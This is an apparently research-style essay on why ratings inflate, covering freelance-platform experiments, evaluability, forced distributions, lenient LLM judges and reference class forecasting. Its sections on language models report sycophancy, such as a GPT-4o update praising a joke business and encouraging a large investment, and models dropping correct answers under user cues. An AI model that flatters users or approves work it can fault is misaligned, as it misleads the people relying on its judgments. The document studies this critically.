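On the same marketplace, Garg and Johari (2018), in *Designing Informative Rating Systems*, tested versions of an extra question on the form that clients fill in after a job. Clients who rated the freelancer from 0 to 5 gave a 5 to 80.6% of jobs, and their average was 4.59. Other clients compared the freelancer with others they had hired, choosing one of six answers from the worst to the best. Numbered from 0 to 5, these answers averaged 3.76. Garg and Johari also tested scales based on adjectives and on the client's expectations. On every verbal scale, at most 35.8% of answers were in the top category.

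The new top answer was also more informative. Clients rehired freelancers at 1.56 times the average rate if they had called them the best they'd ever hired, and at 1.18 times if they had given them a 5. The rate for a 5 could not have been much higher. If 80.6% of freelancers get the top score, their rehiring rate can be at most 1/0.806, or about 1.24 times the average, even if clients never rehire anyone else.

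The adjective scale, which ran from "Terrible" to "Best possible freelancer!", produced an average of 3.65, even lower than the scale that asked clients to compare freelancers with others. Wording that made the top answer hard to give honestly seems to have been enough to lower ratings, even without an explicit comparison. Clients were still generous when they did compare. They rated more than 80% of freelancers above the average of those they had hired, which could be true only if a few terrible hires pulled the average down a long way.

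Some clients were also given a note saying that their answer would not affect the freelancer's score, but this made almost no difference. This counts against the theory that people inflate ratings to protect workers, although clients may have overlooked the note or not believed it. Ratings on the new scales did not rise overall during the 90-day test, but the clients who gave the most ratings became more generous, by perhaps a full point after a hundred ratings.

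### Judging one thing at a time

A rater with nothing at stake can still find it hard to judge an item on its own. Hsee (1996), in *The Evaluability Hypothesis*, asked 116 students to imagine shopping for a second-hand music dictionary with a planned budget of $10 to $50. One dictionary had 10,000 entries and looked like new, and the other had 20,000 entries and a torn cover. Students who saw only one of them offered an average of $24 for the smaller dictionary and $20 for the larger one. Students who saw both offered more for the larger one. The difference between the two single-dictionary groups could have been due to chance (*p* was about 0.1), but the reversal between seeing one and seeing both was highly significant.

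Hsee's explanation is that most people don't know whether 10,000 entries is a lot for a music dictionary, but everyone knows that a torn cover is bad. When they see only one dictionary, they judge it by the cover. When they see two, they can compare the numbers of entries, so those numbers start to affect their judgment.

He checked this with two invented applicants for a programming job. One had better grades but had written 10 programs in the language the job required, while the other had written 70. Students who saw only one applicant said they had a fair idea of how good the grades were but little idea what the number of programs meant. They offered a higher salary to the applicant with better grades, while students who saw both leaned toward the more experienced one.

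In another of Hsee's experiments, unlike the one with the applicants, one option was plainly better. Hsee (1998) found that people who saw one set of dinnerware at a time judged 24 intact pieces more favorably than a set with the same 24 plus seven more intact pieces and a few broken ones. When people saw the two sets side by side, they preferred the larger one.

Range compression may also occur when raters can't tell whether a feature of a work is good or bad. The feature then gives them no reason to move away from a typical score, so works that differ mainly in that feature get similar ratings. Comparing two dictionaries helps a rater judge such a feature, but as with two weak manuscripts, it doesn't show whether both are poor.

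Comparison seems to help in workplace appraisal too. Rilke and Sliwka cite Heneman (1986), Wagner and Goffin (1997) and Goffin and Olson (2011), among others, as finding that people give more varied and more accurate ratings when they compare employees with one another. More varied ratings aren't necessarily lower on average, though.

### What forced distributions cost

Some organizations deal with leniency by using a forced distribution, which fixes how many people can get each grade. For example, the US Army lets senior officers rate no more than half of the officers they assess as "most qualified". Teachers have faced similar quotas on grades. A quota prevents the average from creeping up, and it may also improve performance. Kusterer and Sliwka cite an experiment by Berger and colleagues in which people who worked separately performed better when their evaluators had to differentiate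 between them.

Forcing managers to spread out their grades hurts people in strong groups. The five members of one team might deserve 7, 7, 8, 8 and 9 out of 10, and those of another 2, 3, 4, 5 and 6. If each manager must give one top grade and one bottom grade, someone who deserves a 7 gets the bottom grade in the first team, and someone who deserves a 6 gets the top grade in the second. The order is right within each team, but the grades will mislead anyone who compares them across the company. The first manager also has to choose which of the two people who deserve a 7 gets the bottom grade, and will probably decide based on whatever they happened to see.

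Such mismatches would be common even if the company as a whole fitted the quota exactly. Suppose 20% of all employees deserve the bottom grade and the company forms teams of five at random. About 33% (0.8⁵) of the teams would have nobody who deserves it, 41% would have one such person and 26% would have two or more. A rule that every manager must give exactly one bottom grade would therefore be wrong for most teams. Larger groups reduce the problem unless managers collect the best people in one place.

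Quotas are also hard to apply when ratings arrive one at a time. As Filippas and colleagues note, buyers on a marketplace rate sellers continuously, and a client who has hired one freelancer has no group to spread the grades across. Firms can use a less rigid alternative, the calibration committee, in which supervisors meet to revise one another's proposed ratings. Kusterer and Sliwka cite evidence from a large multinational that such committees tend to reduce leniency, and suggest the committees are most useful where a bonus depends on the rating.

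## Why models rate generously when given nothing to compare

Employers on the freelance marketplace inflated ratings partly because a low one would cause a worker to lose work. A language model has no such relationship with the people it rates, so its generous ratings need another explanation.

Researchers have proposed several explanations for generous ratings. The request may leave the points of the scale undefined, so the model defaults to a typical number. Its training text may contain too few examples of failed work. Training on people's preferences may have made it give ratings that please the user, especially when the user appears to have made the work. Or it may be unable to tell good work from bad, and so give a high rating to anything in which it finds no fault.

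These explanations predict different results. If undefined scales cause the generosity, defining the points should bring scores closer to the experts'. If the training text causes it, ratings should be too high even before preference training. If preference training causes it, a model should become more generous afterward. If the model is flattering the person who made the work, the generosity should disappear when nobody claims the work. If the model can't tell good work from bad, it should give both nearly the same verdicts, and a stricter prompt should make it harsher on both.

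### Scales with undefined points

Vaugrante and Hagendorff (2026), in *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?*, had ten models rate about 500 sentences for toxicity and another 500 for sentiment, then compared the ratings with averages from members of the public. The shortest prompt gave only the task and the scale, while the longest also described the points of the scale and included scored examples. On toxicity, the longest prompt cut the typical gap between a model's average and the human average from 0.21 to 0.12 points on a 1 to 7 scale. On sentiment, it made almost no difference.

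This fits the idea that definitions help when people disagree about what a score means. The human raters agreed more about which sentences were cheerful than about which were toxic, and the models did not need definitions to rate cheerfulness. People probably agree even less about what makes a novel an 8.

Changing the scale could also shift a judge's average by up to 0.93 points after scores were converted to the same range. On a scale from −3 to 3, judges rated toxicity 0.31 points too high on average, perhaps because they took 0 to mean "neutral" rather than the middle of the range. But a high toxicity score is a criticism, so this error isn't generosity. An undefined scale can explain why scores shift, but not why they so often shift upward.

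A second task gives some evidence that models lean toward approval. Vaugrante and Hagendorff showed the same models 600 exam questions, each with a model's answer and the correct one, and asked whether the model's answer was right. The judges were correct 96.5% of the time. With the shortest prompt, 81.3% of their mistakes were approvals of wrong answers, but detailed instructions reduced this to 52.4% while hardly changing overall accuracy. Judges therefore seem to approve doubtful cases when the instructions are vague. Switching models could change the share of mistakes that were approvals even more, by up to 56.1 percentage points.

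The study may understate the problem. For 553 of the 600 answers, the researchers took the judges' own near-unanimous verdict as the truth, so they couldn't detect a wrong answer that nearly every judge approved.

### Training text with few failures in it

Lee (2026) argues in *LLMs Have Made Failure Worth Publishing* that models inherit the optimism of the scientific literature. Lee cites a survey of more than 4,600 papers in which the share reporting positive results peaked at 88.6% in 2005. Another study compared ordinary psychology papers with Registered Reports, which journals agree to publish whatever the result. Positive results appeared in 96% of the 152 ordinary papers but only 44% of the 71 Registered Reports. A model trained on journal papers could easily come to predict that most experiments work. Training on star ratings would similarly lead it to expect high scores, if most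 of those ratings resemble the freelance marketplace's.

Lee presents this as a hypothesis and proposes a test. Researchers would take 200 to 500 completed clinical trials, give a model only what was known at the start of each trial, and ask it for the probability of success. They would then repeat the test after showing the model related trials, using only successes, only failures, or a mix. Lee predicts that showing only successes would make the forecasts worse.

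Lee expects models to give high probabilities to trials that later failed, but any imperfect forecaster will sometimes do that. The average forecast would have to exceed the actual success rate to show that models are too generous. Even then, missing information might not be the cause. Lee notes that over 90% of drug candidates entering clinical trials never reach approval. That figure surely appears many times in models' training data, and a model could have learned it and still fail to apply it to a particular trial.

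Lee also suggests comparing fields. If publication bias is the cause, models should overestimate success most in the fields where journals leave out the most failures. This pattern would be better evidence, because general optimism wouldn't produce it.

### Training on what people prefer

In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023), Sharma, Tong and colleagues ran an early test of whether chatbots flatter their users. They asked chatbots to comment on arguments, poems and mathematical solutions, and varied what the user said about the text. Comments were more positive when users said they had written the text or liked it, and more negative when they said they disliked it. *Chatbots Output Meaningful (but Problematic) Language* (2026) calls this a natural side effect of training models toward answers that human raters prefer.

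The best-known example came two years later, on April 25, 2025, when OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days later because it flattered people. Willison (2025), in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o*, cited a Reddit user's report that the model had called a joke business selling excrement on sticks "genius" and encouraged a $30,000 investment.

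OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update added a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. The company believes this and other changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping flattery in check. Before the release, the automated tests looked good and a small group of users liked the new model. Some expert testers felt its behavior was slightly off, but OpenAI had no test for sycophancy among its release checks and released the model. Because the company changed several things at once, it is unclear from this episode how much the user-feedback reward contributed to the sycophancy.

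*Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (2025) describes a cleaner comparison, in which researchers trained a chat model to earn "Love" reactions from users. The model's tone became more positive, with more exclamation marks, while the length of its answers changed by at most 2%. Ordinary preference data can have a similar influence. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) lists excessive agreement among the features that reward models can learn to favor from it. However, a warmer tone doesn't have to mean a higher score, since a model could write a cheerful review and still give the novel a 4.

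Gupta, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *How Does Alignment Tuning Shape Representations of Sycophancy and Related Cue-Induced Biases*, compared models before and after this kind of training. They added misleading cues to multiple-choice questions, such as a remark that the user believed a wrong answer, and counted how often a model abandoned a right answer for the wrong one. The untrained version of Llama 3.1 8B did so 11 times and the trained version about 5,950 times. In three other model families, the untrained model switched less than 4% as often as the trained one. Qwen 2.5 was the exception, with 5,580 switches before training and about 3,680 after. This may be because its developers had used earlier trained models to filter its pretraining text and write some of it.

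Cues can make a judge harsher as well as more generous. *Grounded but Not Immune* (2026) tested judges that assess whether AI agents completed their tasks. When a judge had correctly approved an agent's work, the researchers told it that the agent had done badly, and when it had correctly rejected the work, they told it that the agent had done well. The negative remark changed more verdicts than the positive one on four of five sets of tasks. On one set of database tasks, for example, the negative remark turned 61% of correct approvals into rejections, while the positive remark turned 34% of correct rejections into approvals.

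This asymmetry doesn't prove that judges are inherently harsh. A judge that approves most things rejects only obvious failures, and praise shouldn't easily reverse those rejections. Its approvals probably include many borderline cases. But the result does show that a suggestible judge will follow cues in either direction, so it isn't necessarily generous.

### Scores when nobody claims the work

Naming an author can lower a model's judgment of a text as well as raise it. Several newer studies have changed the stated author of a text but not the text itself. Germani and Spitale (2025), in *Source framing triggers systematic bias in large language models*, asked four models to evaluate 4,800 statements on social, political and health topics, sometimes naming another model or a person as the author. According to the University of Zurich, all four models agreed much less with a statement when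 the researchers attributed it to a person from China. *The human-authorship halo* (2025) examines the same kind of bias in judgments of literary style, where both people and models react to whether the stated author is human.

Other tests measure whether models favor the user in particular. In *When Truth Is Overridden* (2025), models gave in to a mistaken opinion more often when the prompt used "I believe" than "They believe", and the speaker's claimed expertise made no difference. One of Syco-bench's four flattery tests measures how much a model prefers an idea when it is presented as the user's own. Models differed substantially on each Syco-bench test, and a model's result on one did little to predict its results on the others.

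These experiments measure how much a cue changes a score, so they can't explain why many scores are already high without one. In the study by Girrbach and colleagues mentioned earlier, twelve judges rated pairs of answers to 5,000 requests, with one answer in each pair already marked as worse. Qwen 2.5 70B and a model trained specifically for judging still gave the worse answers an average between 7 and 8 out of 10. The prompts presented each text as a response to somebody's request, so the judges had little reason to think the user had written it.

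Model judges can be generous to anonymous fiction too. In *The Limits of Automatic Evaluation of Creativity in Large Language Models* (2026), a judge read unattributed stories and gave every AI-written one a perfect score for originality, value and creativity. Human readers' scores differed significantly from the judge's. The researchers attribute the result to a preference for text that resembles the judge's own. Such a preference would be a separate cause of generosity, and it could benefit novelists who write with a model's help.

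Sycophancy therefore can't be the whole cause. It may still contribute, since an author who says "this is my first novel" gives the model a cue that these tests left out. Preference training may also make a model positive about everything, no matter who wrote it. Testing this requires comparing a model's verdicts before and after that training.

### Accepting what they cannot fault

Ho, Liu and colleagues (2026) made that comparison as part of a larger study, *SoundnessBench*. They took 1,099 papers submitted to ICLR, removed the results and kept the hypothesis and the planned experiments. They labeled each proposal sound or unsound based on the conference reviewers' soundness scores, leaving out papers with middling scores. Twelve models then judged whether each proposed experiment could properly test its hypothesis.

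On average, the models approved 91.8% of the sound proposals and 74% of the unsound ones. The reviewers had seen the results while the models had not, which could make the comparison unfair. But when machine-learning researchers judged 327 of the proposals using the same information the models had, the models still approved 64.8% of the ones the researchers called unsound.

Preference training doesn't seem to explain this. Ho and colleagues tested a version of Qwen 3.5 from before the later stages of training and found that it approved 81.0% of unsound proposals, compared with 80.8% for the finished model. They conclude that the problem probably starts earlier. Their evidence is weaker than it looks because, in the study by Gupta and colleagues, Qwen was the family whose untrained model already behaved like a trained one. If Qwen 3.5 also learned from text that trained models had written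 or selected, it may have learned to rate generously before its own preference training began. A comparison using Llama or Gemma would be more convincing.

Ho and colleagues also tried a prompt that told the models to reject a proposal unless it was clearly strong. Approvals of unsound proposals fell from 74% to 19.9%, and approvals of sound ones fell from 91.8% to 36.2%. The gap between the two went from 17.8 percentage points to 16.3, so the models became much harsher but no better at telling sound proposals from unsound ones.

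The average hides differences between models. GPT-5.4 separated the proposals better than any other model with the ordinary prompt, but rejected all 1,099 with the strict one. Claude Opus 4.6 improved with the strict prompt, and its gap grew from 25 points to 39, so it could already detect some of the problems with the ordinary prompt but had approved the proposals anyway.

Comparing model sizes helps separate poor judgment from generosity. The smallest Qwen 3.5 model, with 2 billion parameters, approved 71.8% of sound proposals and 69% of unsound ones, which is hardly better than guessing. The 35-billion-parameter version approved 92.8% of sound proposals and 80.8% of unsound ones. It was better at telling the two apart, but it also approved more of the unsound proposals. If poor judgment were the only cause of generosity, it should have approved fewer.

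A judge that can't tell good work from bad could give everything a low score as easily as a high one. If it picks a score in the middle, it will be generous to weak work and harsh to strong work. The twelve essay judges that Sunkavalli compared showed this pattern on a 1,000-point scale, scoring the weakest fifth of the essays an average of 62 points above the human marks and the strongest fifth 216 points below. (Errors in the human marks would exaggerate both figures.) So poor judgment explains why scores bunch together, but leniency also requires a tendency to approve when in doubt.

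Generous ratings are common when judges look for faults. *OSReward* (2026) tested judges on computer tasks that AI agents had attempted, and found that wrong approvals outnumbered wrong rejections by three to one, or about two to one for the strongest judges. Most of the errors came from accepting unfinished tasks. A judge has to notice that something is missing to reject such a task, but not to approve it.

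Models easily notice some faults. When Ho and colleagues replaced the datasets and measurements in 100 sound proposals with ones from an unrelated field, GPT-5.4's approval rate fell from 77% to 1%. But models approved some proposals with subtler problems, sometimes even after mentioning those problems. GPT-5.4 remarked that one proposal didn't measure the efficiency it promised, but still called the proposal sound. The researchers suggest that models may take "sound" to mean only "not fundamentally flawed". If so, part of the generosity comes from an undefined standard. Missing knowledge also contributes. In *The Judge is Part of the Experiment* (2026), giving judges the correct answers doubled the gap between their ratings of right and wrong answers.

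### OptimismBench

Cho and Koshiyama (2026), in *OptimismBench*, looked for optimism in forecasts instead of ratings. They wrote 60 short scenarios, such as a student who has attended most classes before an exam but still finds some topics unfamiliar. They asked each model for the probability that the student would pass and, in a separate request, the probability that the student would not. The two answers should add up to 100%. Cho and Koshiyama call the difference Skew:

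Skew = P(success) + P(failure) − 100

They interpret a positive Skew as optimism and a negative one as pessimism. Of the 16 models they tested, 14 had a positive average Skew, from 4.2 for Gemini Pro 3.1 to 16.6 for GLM-4.7-flash. Only Claude Opus 4.6 (−5.1) and Claude Sonnet 4.6 (−7.7) had negative averages.

The formula doesn't measure optimism. Suppose a fair estimate for the student is 50% either way. A model that gives 60% for passing and 40% for failing is too optimistic by 10 points on both questions, but its Skew is zero. A model that gives 60% for both has a Skew of 20 and counts as very optimistic, though it overstates the chance of failing as much as the chance of passing. Cho and Koshiyama's opening example has the same problem. In it, a model gives a startup a 70% chance of success and a 15% chance of failure, which sounds hopeful, but its Skew is −15.

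For six of the models, they also published the average answer to each question from a smaller run. The last column of this table averages P(success) with 100 minus P(failure), combining the two answers into one estimate of the chance of success.

| Model | P(success) | P(failure) | Skew | Implied chance of success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 57.3 | 55.8 | +13.1 | 51 |
| GPT-5.4 | 54.2 | 55.5 | +9.7 | 49 |
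| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 49.8 | 56.4 | +6.1 | 47 |
| Gemini Flash 3 | 53.8 | 51.2 | +5.0 | 51 |
| Gemini Pro 3.1 | 48.1 | 55.6 | +3.8 | 46 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 43.4 | 48.9 | −7.7 | 47 |

GPT-5.4, Haiku and Gemini Pro are all classed as optimistic, yet they rated failure as more likely than success. Gemini Pro implied a slightly lower chance of success than the "pessimistic" Sonnet. The implied chances for all six models fall between 46% and 51%, and since the scenarios are invented, nobody can say which figure is right. Cho and Koshiyama recognize part of the problem when they describe GPT-5.4-mini as inflating both answers rather than being optimistic.

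Skew measures how far a model overstates whichever outcome the question names. This inconsistency could affect ratings. If a model behaves this way with manuscripts, it would rate a novel generously when asked how good it is and harshly when asked how flawed it is. People usually ask the first question. Cho and Koshiyama didn't test this on creative work, but anyone could by asking a model both questions about the same manuscript.

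Their comparison of models before and after later training still holds in a similar form. Across five pairs of Qwen models, Skew fell by between 5.6 and 16.2 points after the training. Across four pairs of Llama models, it rose by between 15.2 and 40.9 points, although two of the Llama models without the later training gave usable answers only about 60% of the time. Later training therefore changes how readily a model endorses what the question names, and the direction depends on the developer. This comparison doesn't show that the training makes models hopeful. The results for models without the later training don't test Lee's hypothesis either. Six of the eleven had a positive Skew and five a negative one, but a model trained on too much good news could have either.

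To rule out sycophancy, Cho and Koshiyama changed the person in the scenario from a stranger to "you" or a close friend. The effect was under 2 points in both models they tested. But if they measured it as a change in Skew, the test could miss flattery completely. A model flattering the user would rate success as more likely and failure as less likely, and the two changes would cancel out. The scenarios also didn't ask the model to judge anything the user had made, so the result is weak evidence about how a model would judge a novel for its author.

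They also warned GPT-5.4 that AI systems tend to be too optimistic and told it to correct for this. Its average estimate fell by 3.6 points. They compare this drop with the model's Skew of 10 and conclude that the warning removed about a third of the bias. The two figures aren't comparable, because Skew adds two estimates together. If both answers fell by 3.6 points, Skew would have fallen by about 7, which is most of the way to zero. Even that would only mean that the model gave lower numbers, not that it forecast better. The strict prompt in SoundnessBench had much the same effect on most models.

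The result that depends least on the formula comes from 15 control questions in which the scenario stated the probability, such as a graduate program that admits 25% of applicants. Every model repeated the stated figure exactly. This was an easy task, since the models didn't have to adjust the figure for a stronger or weaker applicant. Still, whatever distorts their other forecasts doesn't stop them from using a base rate given in the prompt.

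### What a comparison set could remove

A comparison set should help most with undefined scales. If it includes anchor works that deserve a 3, a 5 and an 8, the model no longer has to guess what those scores mean. The set could also supply the failures missing from the training text, but only if it includes weak and unsuccessful works. A set of only published novels would leave out the same failures. Asking the model to choose between two works should also limit its habit of endorsing whichever work it is asked about, because it can't prefer both.

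Comparison won't make a judge notice a flaw it would otherwise miss. Ho and colleagues tested a system that searches for related papers before it scores a proposal. Even with a passing score of 8 out of 10, it approved about two thirds of the unsound proposals. The system had those papers as background on the field but saw no examples of sound and unsound proposals, so this was only a partial test of comparison. Zhu and colleagues gave GPT-5-mini anchor papers that were much closer to a real comparison set, and the model still rated weak papers generously.

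A comparison set also wouldn't remove the effect of ownership if the model knows which work is the user's. The user can remove that cue by submitting the manuscript without saying who wrote it.

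## Reference class forecasting and the choice of class

People who plan a project usually expect it to go better than it does. In the 1970s the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky proposed a correction that starts with the record of similar projects. It applies to forecasts of a novel's sales as well as a building's completion date.

### The inside and outside views

In *Beware the 'inside view'*, Kahneman recalls leading a team that was writing a textbook on judgment and decision making for Israeli high schools. About a year in, he asked everyone to write down how much longer they needed to finish a draft. The estimates centered on two years. He then asked Seymour Fox, the team's expert on curriculum development, how other teams had fared from the same point. Fox answered that about 40% had never finished and that the rest had taken seven to ten years. He also rated Kahneman's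 team slightly below average. The team carried on anyway and finished eight years later, but by then the education ministry had lost its enthusiasm, and nobody ever used the book.

Fox already knew about the other teams when he made his first estimate, yet it was as hopeful as everyone else's. He and his colleagues had taken what Kahneman and Tversky later called the inside view, which means forecasting from the details of the case. They extrapolated from an outline and a couple of finished chapters. Taking the outside view means treating the case as one member of a reference class and looking at how the other members turned out. This gives a baseline prediction, the forecast someone would make if they knew only which class the case belonged to. The forecaster can then use details of the case to adjust the forecast up or down.

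The inside view tends to be optimistic partly because a plan can fail in many ways, each unlikely. Suppose a building will open on time only if none of ten independent problems occurs, and each has a 5% chance of occurring. The chance of at least one problem is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%. A planner who considers the problems one at a time can reasonably dismiss each one and still be badly wrong about the opening date.

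Kahneman calls the accuracy of Fox's forecast a fluke and doesn't count it as evidence for the outside view. Fox was also working from memory, and an earlier account of the meeting, quoted in *Kahneman's Planning Anecdote*, gives the chance of failure as 50% instead of 40%. An experiment that Flyvbjerg (2006) describes in *From Nobel Prize to Project Management* is better evidence. New college students predicted how well they would do compared with others in their major, and on average they expected to beat 84% of them. Researchers first asked a second group about their own and their peers' entrance scores, and this group's predictions were 20% lower, though still too high. Like Fox, the students already had the relevant information but didn't use it until somebody asked.

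### The five-step correction

The outside view alone would give every novel in a class the same forecast. Kahneman and Tversky (1977), in *Intuitive Prediction*, set out a procedure that also uses an expert's impression of the particular case. One of their examples is a forecast of how many copies a book will sell:

1. The expert chooses a reference class, such as hardcover novels or books on the same topic.
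2. The expert finds the distribution of outcomes in that class. In the example, the books sell 4,000 copies on average.
3. The expert makes an intuitive estimate for this book, which in the example is 12,000 copies.
4. The expert assesses how well such estimates predict sales. The measure is *r*, the correlation between predictions and outcomes.
5. The expert moves the intuitive estimate toward the class average, using this formula:

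corrected estimate = class mean + *r* × (intuitive estimate − class mean)

The formula works for ratings too. If the manuscripts in a class deserve 40 out of 100 on average, a reader gives one of them 90, and *r* is 0.3, the corrected rating is 40 + 0.3 × (90 − 40), or 55.

People tend to match their predictions to their impressions. An editor who says that only one recent book in twenty was more impressive will probably predict sales in the top 5%. But sales also depend on reviews, covers and luck, so some books that impressed the editor less will sell more. If impressions and sales are both measured in standard deviations from their averages, the best linear prediction of sales is the impression multiplied by *r*, the correlation between the two. A book two standard deviations more impressive than average should therefore sell 2*r* standard deviations above average. When *r* is zero, the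 best forecast for every book is the class mean. Kahneman and Tversky's *On the Psychology of Prediction* reports experiments in which people, including those with training, failed to moderate their predictions in this way.

An expert with records of past predictions can calculate *r*. If there are no records, Kahneman and Tversky suggest asking how often the expert could correctly say which of two novels will sell more. If the answer is a proportion *p*, 2*p* − 1 is a crude substitute for *r*. An editor who would be right 80% of the time gets 0.6, which lowers the forecast from 12,000 copies to 8,800. The substitute probably corrects too much in this case. If impressions and sales both followed bell curves, being right 80% of the time would imply an *r* of about 0.81 and a forecast of about 10,500.

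People may also overestimate *r* because they remember the times when a strong first impression proved right. In *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise*, Kahneman and Klein conclude that the value of an intuition depends on how predictable the environment is and how much opportunity the person has had to learn it. Literary agents get little feedback on the manuscripts they reject, so long experience may improve their judgment less than one would expect.

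Bao and colleagues' tests of language model judges on scientific hypotheses give a rough idea of *r*. When choosing between two hypotheses, the judges agreed with the scientist 53% to 61% of the time, which gives an *r* of 0.06 to 0.22. With a class mean of 40, a rating of 90 from such a judge would become a forecast of 43 to 51. These results are for hypotheses rather than novels, but a judge this weak should barely move the forecast from the class mean.

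The formula assumes that intuitive estimates vary as much as outcomes. Kahneman and Tversky check this by asking the expert what share of manuscripts would have made a stronger impression and what share of books sold more than the predicted 12,000 copies. If the two shares are about equal, the expert has matched the prediction to the impression, and the prediction needs correcting.

Models' ratings often break the assumption because they are bunched together. Suppose a model gives the worst manuscripts in the class 70 and the best 80. With a mean of 40 and an *r* of 0.3, the formula would turn these into 49 and 52, so even the worst manuscripts would come out above average. The user should first find where the rating falls among the model's ratings of the whole class, then look up the score that a manuscript in that position deserves, and then apply the correction.

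A similar calculation applies to the range around a forecast. If 90% of the books in a class sell between two figures, the 90% range for a particular book should be √(1 − *r*²) times as wide. For an *r* of 0.4, the range is 92% as wide, so a moderately good expert can narrow it only slightly. Unaided, people make their ranges far too narrow. The true figure typically falls outside their 98% ranges in more than a quarter of cases.

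One objection is that corrected forecasts will almost never predict a bestseller. Kahneman and Tversky accept this, but reply that an imperfect forecaster can identify a few exceptional books only by wrongly calling many others exceptional. A publisher might accept those errors if one bestseller pays for many failures, but would still be wrong to expect 12,000 sales from each book. Kahneman and Tversky also stress that nobody had systematically evaluated their procedure.

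### Evidence from roads and railways

The largest practical test has come from transport projects. Flyvbjerg, a planning researcher, found that costs exceeded forecasts by an average of 44.7% for railways, 33.8% for bridges and tunnels, and 20.4% for roads. Forecasts had not improved over the 70 years his data covered. He attributes the errors to both honest optimism and deliberate understatement by people competing for funds.

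In Flyvbjerg's version of the method, the planner identifies a class of similar completed projects, establishes the distribution of their cost overruns and places the new project in that distribution. Using overruns instead of costs lets planners compare a short bypass with a long motorway, as Kahneman and Tversky had suggested for development projects that otherwise have little in common. Among 172 completed road projects, 80% had overruns of 32% or less. A planner who will accept a 20% risk of going over budget therefore raises an estimate of £100 million to £132 million. For a 50% risk, the increase (called an uplift) is 15%.

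The British government began to require such uplifts after adopting the method in 2003. In 2004 consultants applied them to a planned tram line in Edinburgh. The promoter had estimated that the line would cost about £320 million, including an allowance for risk and optimism. The consultants calculated that a budget of £357 million would have an even chance of being enough, and a budget of £400 million an 80% chance. The line that opened in 2014, on a somewhat different route, cost about £628 million in 2004 prices.

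In *Curbing cost overruns in infrastructure investment*, Park (2021) compared British projects from before and after the change. The average overrun was 38% in an earlier government study of 50 large projects and 5% in 39 transport projects approved after 2003. Park also examined 68 American projects whose planners had not used reference classes. In Britain, 62% of projects stayed within budgets meant to be sufficient half the time, compared with 53% of projects in the United States, where budgets were meant to be sufficient 70% of the time.

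The two British samples cover different mixes of projects. Of the 39 projects in the later sample, 35 were roads, which tend to overrun less than railways or bridges, while the earlier study covered public procurement more generally. Park also left out canceled projects, which may have included some of the worst.

Most of the remaining improvement could come from larger budgets. If roads cost 20.4% more than planned and every budget rises by 15%, the average overrun falls to 1.204/1.15 − 1, or 4.7%, very close to what Park found. Realistic budgets are useful to whoever pays for the roads, but a uniform uplift doesn't help predict which roads will overrun, and the later British projects still ranged from 58% under budget to 176% over. In rating terms, the uplift corrects leniency without changing ranking accuracy.

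In *Reference class forecasting*, Cantarelli, Davis and colleagues reviewed 61 articles on the method and found generally positive but mixed results. In a study of 420 public buildings in Turkey, the method improved cost forecasts. A study of transport projects in Iceland found little reason to adopt it, perhaps because forecasts there were already fairly accurate. A long study of one Danish megaproject found no improvement, and its author argued that politics shapes estimates too deeply for a statistical adjustment to fix them. Some critics dispute that optimism is the main cause of overruns and blame complexity and ordinary error instead.

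The method can also cause planners to reject good projects. In a study of 57 hydropower projects financed by the World Bank, reference class forecasts would have stopped some that lost money but also some worth building, and would not have improved the overall economic return. An author who gives up on a strong novel because most novels fail makes the same kind of mistake. Critics also warn that sponsors can submit a lower first estimate if they know someone will raise it later.

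### Narrow and broad classes

These forecasts all depend on which projects are in the class, and nearly every case belongs to several classes. In a passage quoted in *On the Reference Class Problem* (2014), the philosopher Hans Reichenbach imagined a forty-year-old man with tuberculosis. The man's chance of dying depends on whether we count deaths among forty-year-old men or among people with tuberculosis. Reichenbach proposed using "the narrowest class for which we have reliable statistics."

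That rule doesn't settle every case. Suppose 2% of debut novels find an agent and 10% of novels by writers who have published short stories do, but nobody has counted debut novels by writers who have published short stories. Philosophers following Reichenbach have generally held that we can't draw a conclusion in such a case. Thorn argues in *A Formal Solution to Reichenbach’s Reference Class Problem* that we often can.

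Hájek, in *The reference class problem is your problem too*, argues that all the main interpretations of probability have versions of the problem. These include frequentism, which defines probability as how often something happens in a class, and the view that probability is a personal degree of belief. Devanesan (2023), in *The Reference Class Problem and Probabilities in the Individual Case*, makes a related point about medicine. A doctor who calls a probability a personal belief about one patient must still decide which facts about the patient to base it on. Similarly, a user who is given a 10% chance as a language model's own estimate still needs to know what the estimate is based on.

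The British transport figures show how much the choice of class can matter. The consultancy Oxford Global Projects, whose database grew out of Flyvbjerg's, recalculated the overruns from much larger classes in *Updating the Evidence Behind the Optimism Bias Uplifts for Transport Appraisals* (2020). The last column of the table gives the overrun that 80% of projects did not exceed.

| Class | Projects | Median overrun | 80th percentile |
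|---|---|---|---|
| Railways, 2004 guidance | 46 | 40% | 57% |
| Railways worldwide, 2020 | 355 | 19% | 60% |
| Railways in the UK, 2020 | 18 | 12% | 68% |
| Roads, 2004 guidance | 172 | 15% | 32% |
| Roads worldwide, 2020 | 977 | 16% | 47% |
| Roads in the UK, 2020 | 202 | 18% | 37% |

For a British railway with an estimated cost of £300 million, the median forecast would be £420 million using the 2004 figures, £357 million using the newer worldwide ones and £336 million using the British ones. The British class seems the most relevant, but it has only 18 projects, and the consultancy suggests using at least 20 to 30. Cantarelli and colleagues describe the same trade-off in a study of 52 projects, where matching projects on more characteristics made the forecasts more accurate but less reliable, because fewer projects matched.

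Instead of choosing one class, a forecaster can combine a narrow class with a broad one. If the narrow class has *n* cases, its weight *w* is

*w* = *n*/(*n* + *k*)

and the broad class gets the remaining weight. The constant *k* determines how many close cases it takes to outweigh the broad class. Suppose 3 of 10 very similar novels found an agent (30%), compared with 5% of novels in general, and *k* is 40. Then *w* is 10/50, or 0.2, and the estimate is 0.2 × 30% + 0.8 × 5%, which is 10%. The calculation is equivalent to adding 40 imaginary novels to the 10 real ones, with 2 successes among the 40. That makes 5 successes out of 50.

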